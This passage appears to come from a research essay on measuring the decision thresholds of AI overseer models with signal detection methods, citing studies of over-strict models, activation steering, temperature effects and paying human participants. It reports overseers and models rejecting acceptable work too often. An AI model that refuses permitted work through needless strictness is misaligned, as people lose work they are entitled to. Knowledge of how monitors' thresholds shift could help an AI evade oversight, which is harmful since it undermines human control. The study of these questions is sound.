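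Some of the evidence supports this reply. Being unable to match a review to a restaurant is a reason to doubt a recommendation, and has nothing to do with how bad each error is. When qwen3-next-80b wrongly rejected recommendations, its reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100, almost the same as the 94.9 for its correct approvals. If this means that it gave those recommendations only about a 6% chance of being acceptable, it would have rejected them at almost any c. An overseer that had only become stricter would also reject recommendations it still considered probably fine.

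But the confidence scores could also reflect a very strict standard. An overseer with such a standard could be 94% sure that rejecting was right while thinking the recommendation was probably correct. Rejecting work because nothing confirms it also fits either explanation.

A researcher could help distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in values by asking the overseer, in a separate conversation and with each version of the account, for the probability that each recommendation is acceptable. If the accounts change only beliefs, the stated probabilities will fall, but the overseer will still approve the same share of recommendations at any given stated probability. If the accounts change only values, the stated probabilities will stay the same, and the overseer will approve fewer recommendations at each one.

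Both can happen at once, as they did in the small models that Yamin and colleagues studied. The study described each decision to the models in eight ways, for example as a bet or as insurance. When the models were asked for an immediate answer, seeing the costs shifted their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they gave in the same response, which a change in beliefs can't explain.

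Yamin and colleagues' experiment on medical diagnosis is a more direct test. In one condition, they added to the prompt the probability that the model had given in an earlier conversation. This gave the model no new information about the patient, but it substantially changed the costs that best explained the decisions. A difference in beliefs could explain this change only if the model's original decisions had relied on a different probability from the one it stated.

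### Other wordings, tasks and settings

Dong and colleagues tested whether a model's criterion is stable across wordings and tasks. Each of their questions describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3, and "yes" is correct if the score is above zero. For each of 44 open-weight models, they fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score. The slope measures sensitivity, and the score where the curve crosses 50% is the criterion.

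With step-by-step reasoning turned off, 18 of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well said "yes" less often than the rule warranted. Nearly all the models they retested with five other wordings were still too strict. They also reversed the question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, to see whether models simply preferred to answer "no". This preference explained most of the strictness in four of the 16 models tested this way, but the other 12 were still strict without it.

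The criterion did not carry over reliably to other tasks. Across models, it had almost no correlation with the criterion on three of four other benchmarks, including the tool-calling benchmark on which gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini behaved so differently. The correlation on the fourth was 0.51, but it depended on three models. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. A company that estimates an automated reviewer's threshold on one kind of work would therefore need to estimate it again for other work or after an update.

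The score measures how much an action helps, not how likely it is to be right, so this criterion is not the loss parameter c. The models responded mainly to whether the score was positive, and were no more likely to approve a very helpful action than a slightly helpful one. For nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so their criteria come from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. The results are better evidence of a lasting reluctance to say "yes" than of a precise threshold.

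Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion directly by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. On the tool-calling benchmark, this made one Mistral release call the tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%, while accuracy fell by only three percentage points. An analyst who saw only the decisions could mistake this shift for a change in how the model weighed the two errors.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) examined temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Three small models gave 168,000 answers to factual questions across seven temperatures. The study used the average log-probability a model assigned to an answer's words as the evidence that the answer was correct. Changing the temperature moved both the criterion and sensitivity, whereas a change in payoffs would move only the criterion. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raising the temperature from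 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion from −2.85 to −2.07. It also raised the chance that a correct answer had stronger evidence than a wrong one, from 0.74 to 0.81. The models' accuracy fell, so this rise did not mean that they knew more.

Telling the models to be conservative moved the criterion by no more than 0.11 and lowered sensitivity. The models in this study didn't approve or reject anything, so the study is only indirect evidence about overseers. It also casts doubt on the formula used above for cost ratios, which assumes that the evidence varies equally for acceptable and unacceptable outputs. In Cacioli's data, the standard deviation of the evidence was about 1.2 to 1.9 times as large for correct answers as for wrong ones. If the same were true of an overseer, the formula would overstate its cost ratio by that factor.

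### Telling models the costs

An experimenter who sets the costs knows what c should be and can compare it with the estimate. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using 1,248 variants of medical cases. They asked models how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. Some prompts gave a ratio, from 0.1 to 100, for how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary referral. A missed emergency is a false rejection if sending the patient counts as approval.

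The ratio recovered from GPT-5.4's decisions closely followed the stated ratio across most of the range, even with minimal reasoning. The ratios recovered from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Those from GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models with reasoning turned off hardly changed. When the prompt stated no ratio, the recovered ratio varied between models and with how much reasoning each model did.

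The close match for GPT-5.4 shows that the method can recover a known tradeoff. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because either the method may have failed or the model may have failed to follow the instruction. In the diagnosis experiment, stating the costs moved the recovered ratios away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Paying people for each decision

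Psychologists have run similar tests on people for decades. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, 319 participants saw two squares for 0.3 seconds and judged which contained more dots. In some trials, a correct answer earned three points for one side and one point for the other, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Wrongly rejecting the more valuable side therefore meant missing out on three times as many points as wrongly choosing it.

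The best criterion was about 0.7 from the neutral point, but the median participant moved only 0.19 to 0.30, depending on which side was worth more and whether the points appeared before or after the dots. Those shifts correspond to an apparent cost ratio of about 1.4 to 1.6, when the true ratio was 3. A participant who moves a third of the way to the best criterion loses only about 2% of the points they could expect to earn.

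People responded much more to information about how likely each answer was. When the instructions said that one side was three times as likely to be correct, they behaved as though it were about 2.2 to 2.4 times as likely. The hints were in fact right only 66% of the time, so the true odds were about 2 to 1.

Higher stakes don't necessarily solve the problem. The experiments in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* gave participants little or no useful memory to rely on and made one type of error especially serious. The best policy was to follow a simple rule that avoided that error. Participants in the first experiment still made it at least 25% of the time on average, even though they got a warning after each error. They did about as badly in a second experiment, where the error cost them money. Most kept relying partly on information they knew was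 useless.

Participants may have cared about more than the points, so these failures don't prove that inverse decision theory measured people's values wrongly. If someone in the dots experiment valued being right for its own sake as much as an extra 3.4 points, the real stakes would be 6.4 to 4.4, a ratio of about 1.45, which is close to what the decisions imply. This would also explain why people responded more to probabilities, since wanting to be right gives them no reason to ignore probabilities.

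A second payoff ratio could help separate the two explanations. If the valuable side were worth nine points instead of three, someone who wanted to be right would have a ratio of 12.4 to 4.4, or about 2.8. Someone who cared only about points but always moved a third of the way to the best criterion would seem to have a ratio of about 2.1.
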